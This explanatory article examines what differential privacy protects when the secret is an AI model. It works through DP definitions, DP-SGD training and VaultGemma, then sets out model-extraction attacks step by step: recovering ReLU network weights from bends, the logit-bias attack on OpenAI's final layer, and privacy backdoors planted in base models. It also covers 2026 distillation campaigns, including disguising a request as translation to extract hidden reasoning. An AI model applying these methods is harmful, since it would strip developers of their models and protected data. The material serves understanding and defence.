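# What differential privacy can and cannot protect when the secret is a model

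## What does differential privacy promise, and about whom?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for releasing results that come from confidential data. It limits how much a published statistic or trained model can reveal about any one record in the dataset. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists Apple, Google, Meta, LinkedIn and the US government (for its 2020 census) among the organisations that have adopted DP.

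AI developers and outside evaluators also have secrets that are not records about people. A company may want to keep a model's weights secret, the numbers learned in training that, with the architecture, make up the model. An evaluator may hide test questions so that developers can't train on them. Either may hold capability information, facts about what a model can do, such as its success rate on a class of tasks. Whether differential privacy, which was designed for people's records, covers any of these secrets depends on its exact definition.

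Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe DP as a data holder's promise to a person in the data: "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise", by letting a study use your record, whatever other information is available. Earlier methods could not guarantee protection against someone with other information. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, spent $20 to find the governor's file by comparing the records with Cambridge's voter roll. Six people in the city had his birth date, and of the three who were men, only he lived in his zip code.

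Publishing only totals and averages does little to protect individuals. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company of 25 people that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires Rick, and updates the average to $505,000. Neither average reveals Rick's salary alone, but anyone who sees both can calculate it as 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. Exact answers permit this kind of subtraction, so a private procedure has to involve randomness.

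### The definition

Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring inputs are the pairs that a privacy definition requires to be hard to tell apart. In standard DP, they are two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. The left side of the formula contains the probability that the procedure, run on D, gives a result in S, and the right side contains the same probability for D′. S can be any event, such as "the published average exceeds 40". The probabilities come from the procedure's own random choices, so the formula requires no assumptions about how the data arose. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so neither probability can be much larger than the other.

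The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0 the output ignores the data entirely, so it is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 0.1 one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11, and at ε = 1 by a factor of at most 2.72. The term δ lets this bound fail in rare cases. It has to be very small, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With δ = 1/N, that procedure would expose, on average, one person's whole record from a dataset of N people. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets δ below 1/N, for instance at 1/N^1.1.

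### Randomised response

The oldest procedure that meets the definition dates from 1965, four decades before the definition itself, when the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to survey people about traits they would rather not admit to. In the version that Fioretto and colleagues describe, each respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. A "yes" doesn't prove that a respondent has the trait, because the coin may have produced it. People with the trait say "yes" with probability 3/4, and people without it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

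The general version keeps the true bit with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1 it keeps the truth 73% of the time. If 3,000 of 10,000 respondents have the trait, the expected number of "yes" answers is 0.731 × 3,000 + 0.269 × 7,000, or about 4,076. The analyst knows the flipping rate and can correct for it on average by computing (0.4076 − 0.269)/(0.731 − 0.269), which gives 30%. The table shows this example for four values of ε. Suppose an observer thinks a particular respondent has a 1% chance of having the trait. The fourth column shows how far the observer should raise that estimate after seeing the respondent's "yes".

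| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | True bit kept | A 1% suspicion becomes | Typical error in the count (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1,000 people |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 96 people |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 6.9% | 43 people |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% | under 1 person |

Ponomareva and colleagues describe privacy protection as strong when ε is below one and reasonable when it is below ten. At ε = 10 randomised response protects almost nobody, so calling values near ten reasonable depends on the attacker usually seeing far less than the worst case allows. Demelius, Kern and Trügler (2023), in *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*, report that known attacks on trained models repeatedly extracted much less than the bound permits, and that practitioners chose large values of ε as a result. Such tests cannot rule out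 that a stronger attack will extract as much as the bound permits.

### Noise on a statistic

If people trust a curator with their raw data, the curator can compute the exact result and add noise to it once. The amount of noise needed depends on the result's sensitivity, which is the most the result can change between neighbouring datasets. A count has sensitivity 1 because one person changes it by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale of the distribution is the sensitivity divided by ε. For the count of 3,000 at ε = 1, the typical error drops from 96 people to 1.4.

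Fioretto and colleagues calculate how much noise DP adds to the average age of 10,000 people aged between 0 and 100. One person can move the average by at most 100/10,000 = 0.01 years. At ε = 0.5 the noise has scale 0.02, and the published average is within 0.06 years of the truth 95% of the time. With 100 people, the same calculation gives an error of up to six years. DP therefore distorts statistics about large groups much less than statistics about small ones.

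### Four properties

Budgets add up over answers. If one release satisfies DP with ε₁ and another with ε₂, the two together satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂, because the probability ratios multiply. For long series of answers, a tighter theorem gives a smaller total ε but adds some δ. For 10,000 answers at ε = 0.01 each, plain addition gives a total of 100, while the tighter theorem gives about 6.3 with an added δ of one in a million. The total still grows with every answer. Dwork and Roth state the general law behind this: under any method of protection, overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy.

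Further processing of an output cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the raw data. For example, a statistics office can round its noisy counts or set the negative ones to zero. The guarantee also holds against any algorithm an attacker runs on the counts, including one not yet invented.

For k records together, the bound weakens to e^(kε), because changing the records one at a time multiplies the ratio by at most e^ε at each step. At ε = 1, the factor is 7.4 for two records and 22,026 for ten. This bound, known as group privacy, also applies to one person who contributes several records. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, someone with two accounts in a system that protects single accounts has an effective ε of 2 instead of 1. The same holds for a fact that recurs in several people's data, such as an illness that five relatives mention.

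The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows, even if that includes the full procedure and every record except one, and however much computing power the attacker has. Netflix published viewing histories without names, and researchers identified subscribers by matching the histories with public film ratings on the Internet Movie Database. Dwork and Roth observe that if Netflix had released the information through a DP procedure, the public ratings would have helped an attacker no more against a subscriber in the dataset than against somebody outside it.

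### Training a model with differential privacy

A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step the training program computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that the model's error on some examples falls. A single unusual record can produce a very large gradient and leave a lasting mark on the weights, and language models do sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. DP training caps that influence. The standard method, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016 under the name DP-SGD, changes each step as follows:

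1. The program draws a random batch of records.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
3. It adds the gradients together and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides by the batch size and moves the weights in the resulting direction.
5. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

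Clipping fixes the sensitivity, as the age limit of 100 did for the average, so the program can add the right amount of noise. Random batches reduce the privacy loss further because any given record is left out of most steps. The finished weights then satisfy DP for the training records, and so does every answer the model gives, because answering questions is further processing of the weights. If an owner instead trains the model in the ordinary way and adds noise to each prediction, every answer uses more of the privacy budget, as Demelius and colleagues point out.

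Differential privacy's guarantee concerns a model's training data. It limits membership inference, which tests whether a given item was in that data. Demelius and colleagues classify model extraction, which copies a model through its answers, as an attack on the model rather than the data.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion weights that Google trained with DP for 100,000 steps, on batches of about 518,000 text sequences, with σ = 0.614. The paper's accounting gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The batches have to be that large because training adds noise to all billion coordinates at once. The noise has a total length of about 19,000 times the limit C, which would overwhelm the gradients of a small batch.

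The team then tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens (word fragments) of each of about a million passages from the training data and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every comparable Gemma model without DP did so at a detectable rate. DP also lowered performance on ordinary benchmarks. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on the question-answering test TriviaQA, against 39.8% for a Gemma 3 model of the same nominal size, and Sinha and colleagues judge it about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

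### What the definition leaves open

Differential privacy limits only the difference that one person's participation makes. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of a man it knows smokes. Dwork and Roth say the study has not leaked his information, because his premiums would rise whether or not his record was in the data. The finding harmed him, though it may also have helped him if it led him to quit smoking.

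Differential privacy (DP) draws the line there because, as Dwork (2011) points out in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, the analyst and the adversary are the same party in data analysis. A good cipher can give an eavesdropper nothing because the intended reader is someone else, but a data release that taught the adversary nothing would also teach the analyst nothing. One may still find the line too generous to the people who publish findings, and Demelius and colleagues grant that DP is one interpretation of privacy among several and may not be the one people expect.

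A DP release therefore preserves facts about the whole population almost exactly, and a better procedure preserves them more precisely. Some of these facts may be an organisation's secrets. For example, a company might regard the share of its training records that come from one supplier as a trade secret. If that share is large, it depends on many records, so DP for single records does not hide it.

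### Which inputs count as neighbours

What the formula protects depends entirely on the meaning of "neighbouring datasets", because the formula itself does not mention people. Ponomareva and colleagues write that the guarantee "hinges" on this phrase. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise defines *unit of privacy* as "the choice of definition for neighboring datasets", wording taken from the agency's official guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

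The choice of which datasets count as neighbours is partly technical. Two neighbours may differ by one added or removed record, or by one replaced record. Replacement is a removal plus an addition, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes a guarantee under replacement as roughly "twice as strong" at the same ε. The US Census Bureau uses replacement for the 2020 census. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that in a full census, we can presume that each person's response exists, so we need to protect its content.

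The larger part of the choice is what counts as one record. A record may be a single email or everything one user ever wrote. For data in the form of a network, *Chasing Accuracy and Privacy, and Catching Both in Differentially Private Histogram Publication* (2019) distinguishes protecting one connection from protecting one member with all their connections. VaultGemma's record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues count repeated sequences as separate records. By group privacy, a one-sequence document that appears seven times has an effective ε of 14, which allows a ratio of about 1.2 million.

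A narrower choice of neighbours makes DP easier to achieve but protects less. Under "label DP", neighbouring datasets differ only in one person's label (the outcome that a model learns to predict), so the rest of the record gets no protection. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) objects that such variants are still called DP even though someone has to judge, for each system, whether they protect enough. The original definition was meant to make that judgement unnecessary. Broader choices protect more but are harder to achieve. For example, a group of hospitals might want DP to hide each hospital's entire contribution. Ponomareva and colleagues note that fine-tuning a language model with DP typically takes at least tens of thousands of protected units, and that so many hospitals would be very hard to find.

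Applying the definition to an AI developer's secrets also requires choosing which versions of a secret count as neighbours. Because a hidden test is a list of questions, an obvious choice is to treat two versions as neighbours if they differ in one question. For weights, the neighbours could be two models that differ in a single weight, two models whose training data differ in one record, or any two models at all, and each choice gives a guarantee about a different thing. A model's success rate on a class of tasks is harder to fit into the definition because it is an average over many attempts, more like the link between smoking and cancer than like one smoker's file.

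## How much of a model can outsiders recover from its answers?

Any guarantee for a model's weights would have to stop attacks that already exist, and many of them need only a customer's access. In model extraction, which copies a model through its answers, some attackers want the exact weights. Others settle for part of them, or for a functional copy, a model that behaves like the original on the tasks that matter, whatever its weights are. Researchers have extracted the exact weights of small networks and the final layer of commercial language models. The large campaigns that American AI companies reported in 2026 aimed at functional copies. (An intruder who steals the weight files from a company's servers doesn't need to query the model at all.)

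### Solving for the weights

The easiest model to extract is a linear one. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

A linear model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, which are one weight for each input and an intercept b. Each exact answer gives one linear equation in these numbers, so d + 1 queries that give independent equations determine the model. Suppose a model with two inputs answers 5 to (0, 0), 8 to (1, 0) and 3 to (0, 1). The first answer gives b = 5, the second then gives w₁ = 3 and the third gives w₂ = −2. The attacker can now compute the model's answer to any input without querying it again.

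The same method works on logistic regression, a common model that turns a linear sum into a probability p. The attacker computes ln(p/(1 − p)), which recovers the linear sum, and then solves the equations as before. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on models hosted by Amazon.

### Finding where a neuron switches on

Neural networks are harder to solve because they contain non-linear steps. The best-studied attacks target networks that use one called ReLU. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. ReLU outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network behaves like a linear model. If an attacker moves the input along a straight line and plots the output, the graph consists of straight pieces joined at bends, where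 some neuron switches on or off.

A bend reveals the weights of the neuron that causes it. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, explain this with a network of two inputs and two neurons. With numbers filled in, such a network could be

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂) + 5·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

At the point (3, −1), the first neuron's sum is exactly zero and the second neuron is on. On the side where the first neuron is off, the output changes by 10 per unit of x₁ and by −5 per unit of x₂. On the other side, it changes by 12 and 1, respectively. The difference, (2, 6), is the first neuron's weights (1, 3) multiplied by 2, because the second neuron contributes equally to both sides and cancels out.

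For a whole network, the attack that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* goes through these steps:

1. The attacker queries points along a line, looks for two nearby stretches with different slopes, and narrows the interval between them until it locates the bend.
2. Around the bend, the attacker measures the slopes on both sides. Their difference gives the neuron's weights up to a common factor, and the position of the bend then gives its bias.
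3. The attacker groups the measurements that come from the same neuron. In deeper layers this matters more, because a neuron that is off in the previous layer hides one of the weights, and the attacker has to find it at another bend.
4. The attacker works out on which side of the bend each neuron is on, which fixes the sign of its weights.
5. Once a layer is known, the attacker can calculate its outputs for any input and use them as the inputs for attacking the next layer. The final layer is linear, so it takes only a system of linear equations.

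The common factor in step 2 does not affect the copy's answers. In the example, a neuron with weights (2, 6) whose output counts once contributes the same amount as a neuron with weights (1, 3) whose output counts twice. *Normal Alignment* (2026) therefore defines success as recovering the network's function, up to rescaling neurons by positive factors and reordering them within a layer. "Exact weights" has this meaning throughout the literature on these attacks. The sign does matter, because reversing it swaps the sides on which the neuron is on and off.

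Recovering the signs was the bottleneck for some years. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recovered a network of about 100,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, using about three million queries in under an hour. But they found the signs by trying combinations, and each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations. Kurian and Aysu report that this limited the attack to networks of at most three layers. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search with a polynomial-time method and recovered the signs in a network with eight hidden layers and over a million weights. Foerster and colleagues combined the two stages into a complete attack the same year.

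Work from 2026 has removed several conditions that the early attacks needed. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* assumed that the attacker sees the model's numerical output. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) needs only the label that the model outputs, such as "cat". The attack recovered networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, except for neurons that never or almost never switch on, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random inputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) works without the attacker knowing the number and size of the layers. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) improves the measurements by using all of a network's outputs together, including at 16-bit precision.

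These networks are still tiny next to a language model. Even VaultGemma, a small language model, has about 10,000 times as many weights as the digit reader of 2020. The attacks also rely on changing an input very slightly and measuring the effect, but a chatbot accepts only whole tokens. Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their outputs have no sharp bends to find. Smooth functions may not remain an obstacle, since Wu and colleagues cite extensions to other activation functions and to convolutional and graph networks. No published attack of this kind has come close to recovering the full weights of a production language model.

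### A defence that makes neurons alike

Kurian and Aysu proposed the first defence designed against these attacks. It changes only the training. In addition to the usual penalty for errors, the training program penalises differences between the weights of chosen pairs of neurons in a layer:

total loss = task loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖².

The number λ sets how strongly the program pulls the pairs together, which is meant to make similar neurons switch at the same points. The difference in slopes at a bend then mixes the weights of two neurons, and the attacker can't separate them. Wu and colleagues report that the defence changed accuracy by less than 1% in their tests. The attacks recovered unprotected networks in between 14 minutes and four hours, but had not recovered the protected ones when the tests ended after 48 hours.

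The argument does not hold when the neurons are identical. Suppose two identical neurons have outgoing weights 2 and 5. The difference in slopes at their shared bend is 7 times their shared incoming weights, so its direction is correct, and the attacker can replace both neurons with one whose outgoing weight is 7. The defence can therefore work only with neurons that are similar but not identical, which generally switch at slightly different points. Whether a probe crosses both points depends on the size of the attacker's step.

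Wu and colleagues measured how often a probe made two first-layer neurons switch. They used six protected networks trained on handwritten digits, with first layers of 8 to 64 neurons, and sent probes in 1,571 directions around each bend the attack had found. At the three smallest step sizes, up to about 0.00003, no probe did this in any network. At a step size of 0.0001, 15 of 301,632 probes did so in one network, and none did in the other five.

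So the original attack had failed for a different reason. Its program assigned two measurements to the same neuron if about ten of their 784 weight ratios agreed. Different neurons with similar weights easily pass this test, and a single false match merges two groups. In the protected network with 64 neurons per layer, the program made 50,074 false matches and put all 64 first-layer neurons into one group. Wu and colleagues replaced the test with one that checks whether a single scaling factor fits all the shared weights and whether the biases match. The attack then recovered all of the first layer's weights, up to scale and sign, in all six networks, where it had previously recovered none. The relative errors were at most about one part in five million.

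The evaluation covered only the first layer, but the defence's designers recommend protecting just that layer because, they argue, attackers have to get through it to reach the others. The original tests showed only that one attack program failed within a time limit, whereas a differential privacy guarantee holds whatever program the attacker runs.

### The final layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited a weakness specific to language models to recover the final layer of models that OpenAI was selling access to.

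To choose the next token, a language model first turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. The final layer is a table of weights W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the list gives every token a score, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,024, each answer contains 50,000 scores determined by only 1,024 numbers. All possible answers therefore lie in a flat 1,024-dimensional space inside the 50,000-dimensional one, much as a flat sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.

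An attacker can count these dimensions. The attacker sends more than h different prompts and places the resulting scores side by side as the columns of a table Q. Each column is W multiplied by a different list, so

Q = W · H,

where H contains the unknown lists. After the first h independent answers, every further answer is a combination of earlier ones. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition measures how much each independent direction contributes to Q. The first h values are sizeable and the rest are close to zero, so the attacker finds h by counting up to the drop.

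The same calculation gives the final layer in the form W · G, where G is an unknown h-by-h table of numbers. The attacker cannot determine G from the scores alone, because the owner could multiply W by G and adjust the preceding lists to compensate without changing the model's answers.

OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the score of any token. The attackers used a large bias to lift four tokens into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, compared the five, and subtracted the bias. They then repeated this with the next four tokens. Covering a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 12,500 such requests for one prompt.

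Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer, up to G, of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but they did not publish, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One fix that Carlini and colleagues suggest is to refuse requests that combine biases with log-probabilities. Their paper also describes slower versions of the attack that work without log-probabilities, so this fix makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent it.

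Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently had the same idea in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. Their 2025 paper, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, uses the fact that most language models rescale the list of h numbers to a fixed length before the final layer, which puts the scores on the surface of an ellipse within the flat space. An attacker who knew the ellipse could narrow G down to roughly a rotation. They recovered the ellipse for small models but judged the method infeasible for production ones. An ellipse in h dimensions has about h²/2 unknown coefficients, so at a width of 4,096 the attacker would need about 8.4 million complete sets of scores.

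The method reveals with high precision facts that companies keep confidential, but it gives no information about the many layers before the last one. An attacker with only the final layer cannot run the model.

### Copying behaviour by distillation

A company can acquire a rival's capabilities without the rival's weights through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The company sends the teacher many prompts and trains the student to make each token of the answers more probable. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the student learns from the steps as well. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the training program then reinforces those with high grades. All of this works with ordinary text, so the attacker doesn't need scores or precise numbers.

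Distillation is standard practice when the owner permits it. AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and it can work very well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned a model of 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger reasoning model R1. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, while the same base model solved 47.0% after long training by trial and error without a teacher model.

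A copy can match a model's answers without having the same weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) combines extracting a small network's weights with training a copy on the network's labels. When the researchers searched for signs without direct access to the original's weights, they recovered the signs less accurately, but the finished copy still agreed with the original on most predictions. Keeping every weight secret would therefore not by itself prevent someone from making a functional copy.

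### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers went through resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

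Anthropic based the attribution on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Prompts it traced to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to grade answers against criteria. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. That would be odd for ordinary customers, though outsiders have only Anthropic's description of it.

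In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

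Many of the later campaigns tried to extract the model's reasoning, which companies usually show to customers only as a summary. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, describes an attacker who disguised the request as a translation job by asking Claude to put its preceding "working memory" into Japanese. OpenAI reported a similar campaign on 30 September. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the activity began in the first week of July, and the operators manipulated exchanges with the model to make it reproduce its protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered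 no hard evidence.

The broadest accusation came from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. In a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation, they said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly used. It includes GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 and the original V3. The agencies may mean later versions released under the same names, but the advisory gives R1's release as early 2025.

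### What the accused and the critics reply

Few of the accused companies have answered in detail. The three labs accused in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Internazionale reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations.

The most specific reply concerns Moonshot's model Kimi K3. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building it with outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. According to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, answered that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in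 15 days would be a Guinness record. The dates are a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 entirely from Fable's answers, but a weaker one against it having used some of those answers in the last stage of training, since fine-tuning takes far less time than training a model from the beginning.

China rejected the accusation and said its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers elsewhere also objected, some citing a lack of evidence and others citing K3's own technical innovations. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) objects to the word "theft" because distillation is widely accepted in the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is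 widely accepted. The dispute is over permission and whether breaking a company's terms of use amounts to stealing.

### How much the copies gained

The accusers have published counts of exchanges, accounts and tokens. If the attributions are right, these counts show a large effort to collect answers, but not how much the student models improved as a result. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the extracted answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies have the data to do this for their own models.

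The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of six Chinese companies' distillation campaigns that distillation is the core of those companies' AI development. Anthropic writes that the advances of the labs it accuses depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic measures the benefit, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit, which also depends on how useful the answers are and what the student model's developer does with them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, adds that it depends on the computing power available for training.

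DeepSeek's published experiment used about 800,000 examples, roughly five times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February and about a sixteenth of the number it attributed to MiniMax. The comparison is rough because an exchange is not the same as a carefully selected training example. It suggests that the larger campaigns could have collected enough material to change a model substantially, but it doesn't show whether they did.

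OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, comes closest to a controlled test of the campaigns' target. The company trained students from the same base model in two ways, as 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes. One group learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from the summaries and final answers that customers see. The students trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that their advantage held after some further reinforcement learning. This supports the companies' claim that hidden reasoning is worth protecting. But OpenAI had its own model's full reasoning, while outsiders have only what they manage to extract, so the test cannot show how much any of the accused companies gained.

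## Does training with differential privacy keep a model's weights secret?

Training with differential privacy protects the records that a model learned from. It adds noise to the model's weights, but that noise doesn't protect them from extraction. The proof of the privacy protection assumes that the attacker already has the weights.

### The weights are the published output

The definition of DP compares a procedure's outputs on two neighbouring datasets. In DP training, the procedure is the training program and the output is the finished model. Szyller and Asokan (2022) state the definition this way in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, with sets of possible models as the outcomes. Because the bound holds for every set of models, someone who reads every weight still learns no more about a record than ε and δ allow. The definition does not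 limit what that person learns about the weights.

For example, a training program that ignores its data and always produces the same weights satisfies DP with ε = 0. The guarantee would still hold if its owner published the weights.

The noise does not hide the weights either. It obscures each training record's effect on them, but the company runs its service on the noisy weights, so a thief who obtains them has the model customers pay for. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, states that DP "does not provide guarantees against model extraction attacks" because its purpose is to protect the training data.

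The standard proof assumes that the attacker sees the weights after every training step, and it adds up the privacy loss from each one. A thief usually gets only the final weights, but *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) reports an attack on the finished model in which the measured leakage still came close to the proof's limit. The attacker publishes a base model with tampered weights, and a victim fine-tunes it with DP on private data. Some of the tampered weights change only if a particular record is in that data, so the attacker can query the finished model and look for the change.

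### VaultGemma's weights are public

The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. Google trained VaultGemma with ε ≤ 2.0 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and according to its model card, Google's *vaultgemma-1b*, anyone who accepts the licence can download the weights immediately. If someone with the weights initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain sequence was in the training data, no analysis of the weights can raise that estimate above 88%, leaving δ aside.

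Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* explains the guarantee informally. The model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. Any copy of the model can generally provide that fact too.

This protection lowers the model's accuracy. *VaultGemma* reports that its model scored 39.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, while the Gemma 3 model of similar size scored 61.0%. The much older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 47.9%. VaultGemma did better than GPT-2 on TriviaQA, however, scoring 11.2% against 6.0%.

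No developer appears to have released a DP-pretrained language model larger than VaultGemma by November 2026. That month, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of a DP-pretrained model. Developers apply DP to larger models only when fine-tuning them. In *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on Google's software for DP training, the company's engineers report fine-tuning models with several billion weights on thousands of machines.

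DP fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The base model may have memorised passages from its pretraining data, and the noise added during fine-tuning does not erase them. Conversely, VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't cover data added in later fine-tuning.

### What the owner still has after a theft

DP training still helps the owner of a stolen model, because the privacy bound on each training record continues to hold. Anything the thief does with the weights, such as compressing the model, fine-tuning it or searching it for traces of a particular person, is further processing and can't weaken the bound.

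The same applies to a copy made by distillation. *DP-OPD* (2026) describes an existing method, DistilDP, that relies on this. A teacher model trained with DP writes synthetic text, and a smaller student model learns from that text and from the teacher's outputs. The student's training adds no noise, but its weights still satisfy DP for the teacher's training records. In the setup the paper follows, the teacher is a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights and the student has 82 million. A rival who distils a model without permission does much the same thing, so the rival's copy also inherits the bound.

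Theft of an ordinary model can put the people in its training data at greater risk because, as Demelius and colleagues point out, a successful extraction can make it easier to reconstruct sensitive information about that data. If the model was trained with DP, the original privacy bound already covers these follow-up attacks. A hospital that used DP to train a model on patient records would lose control of the model if it were stolen, but could still keep its privacy promise to the patients.

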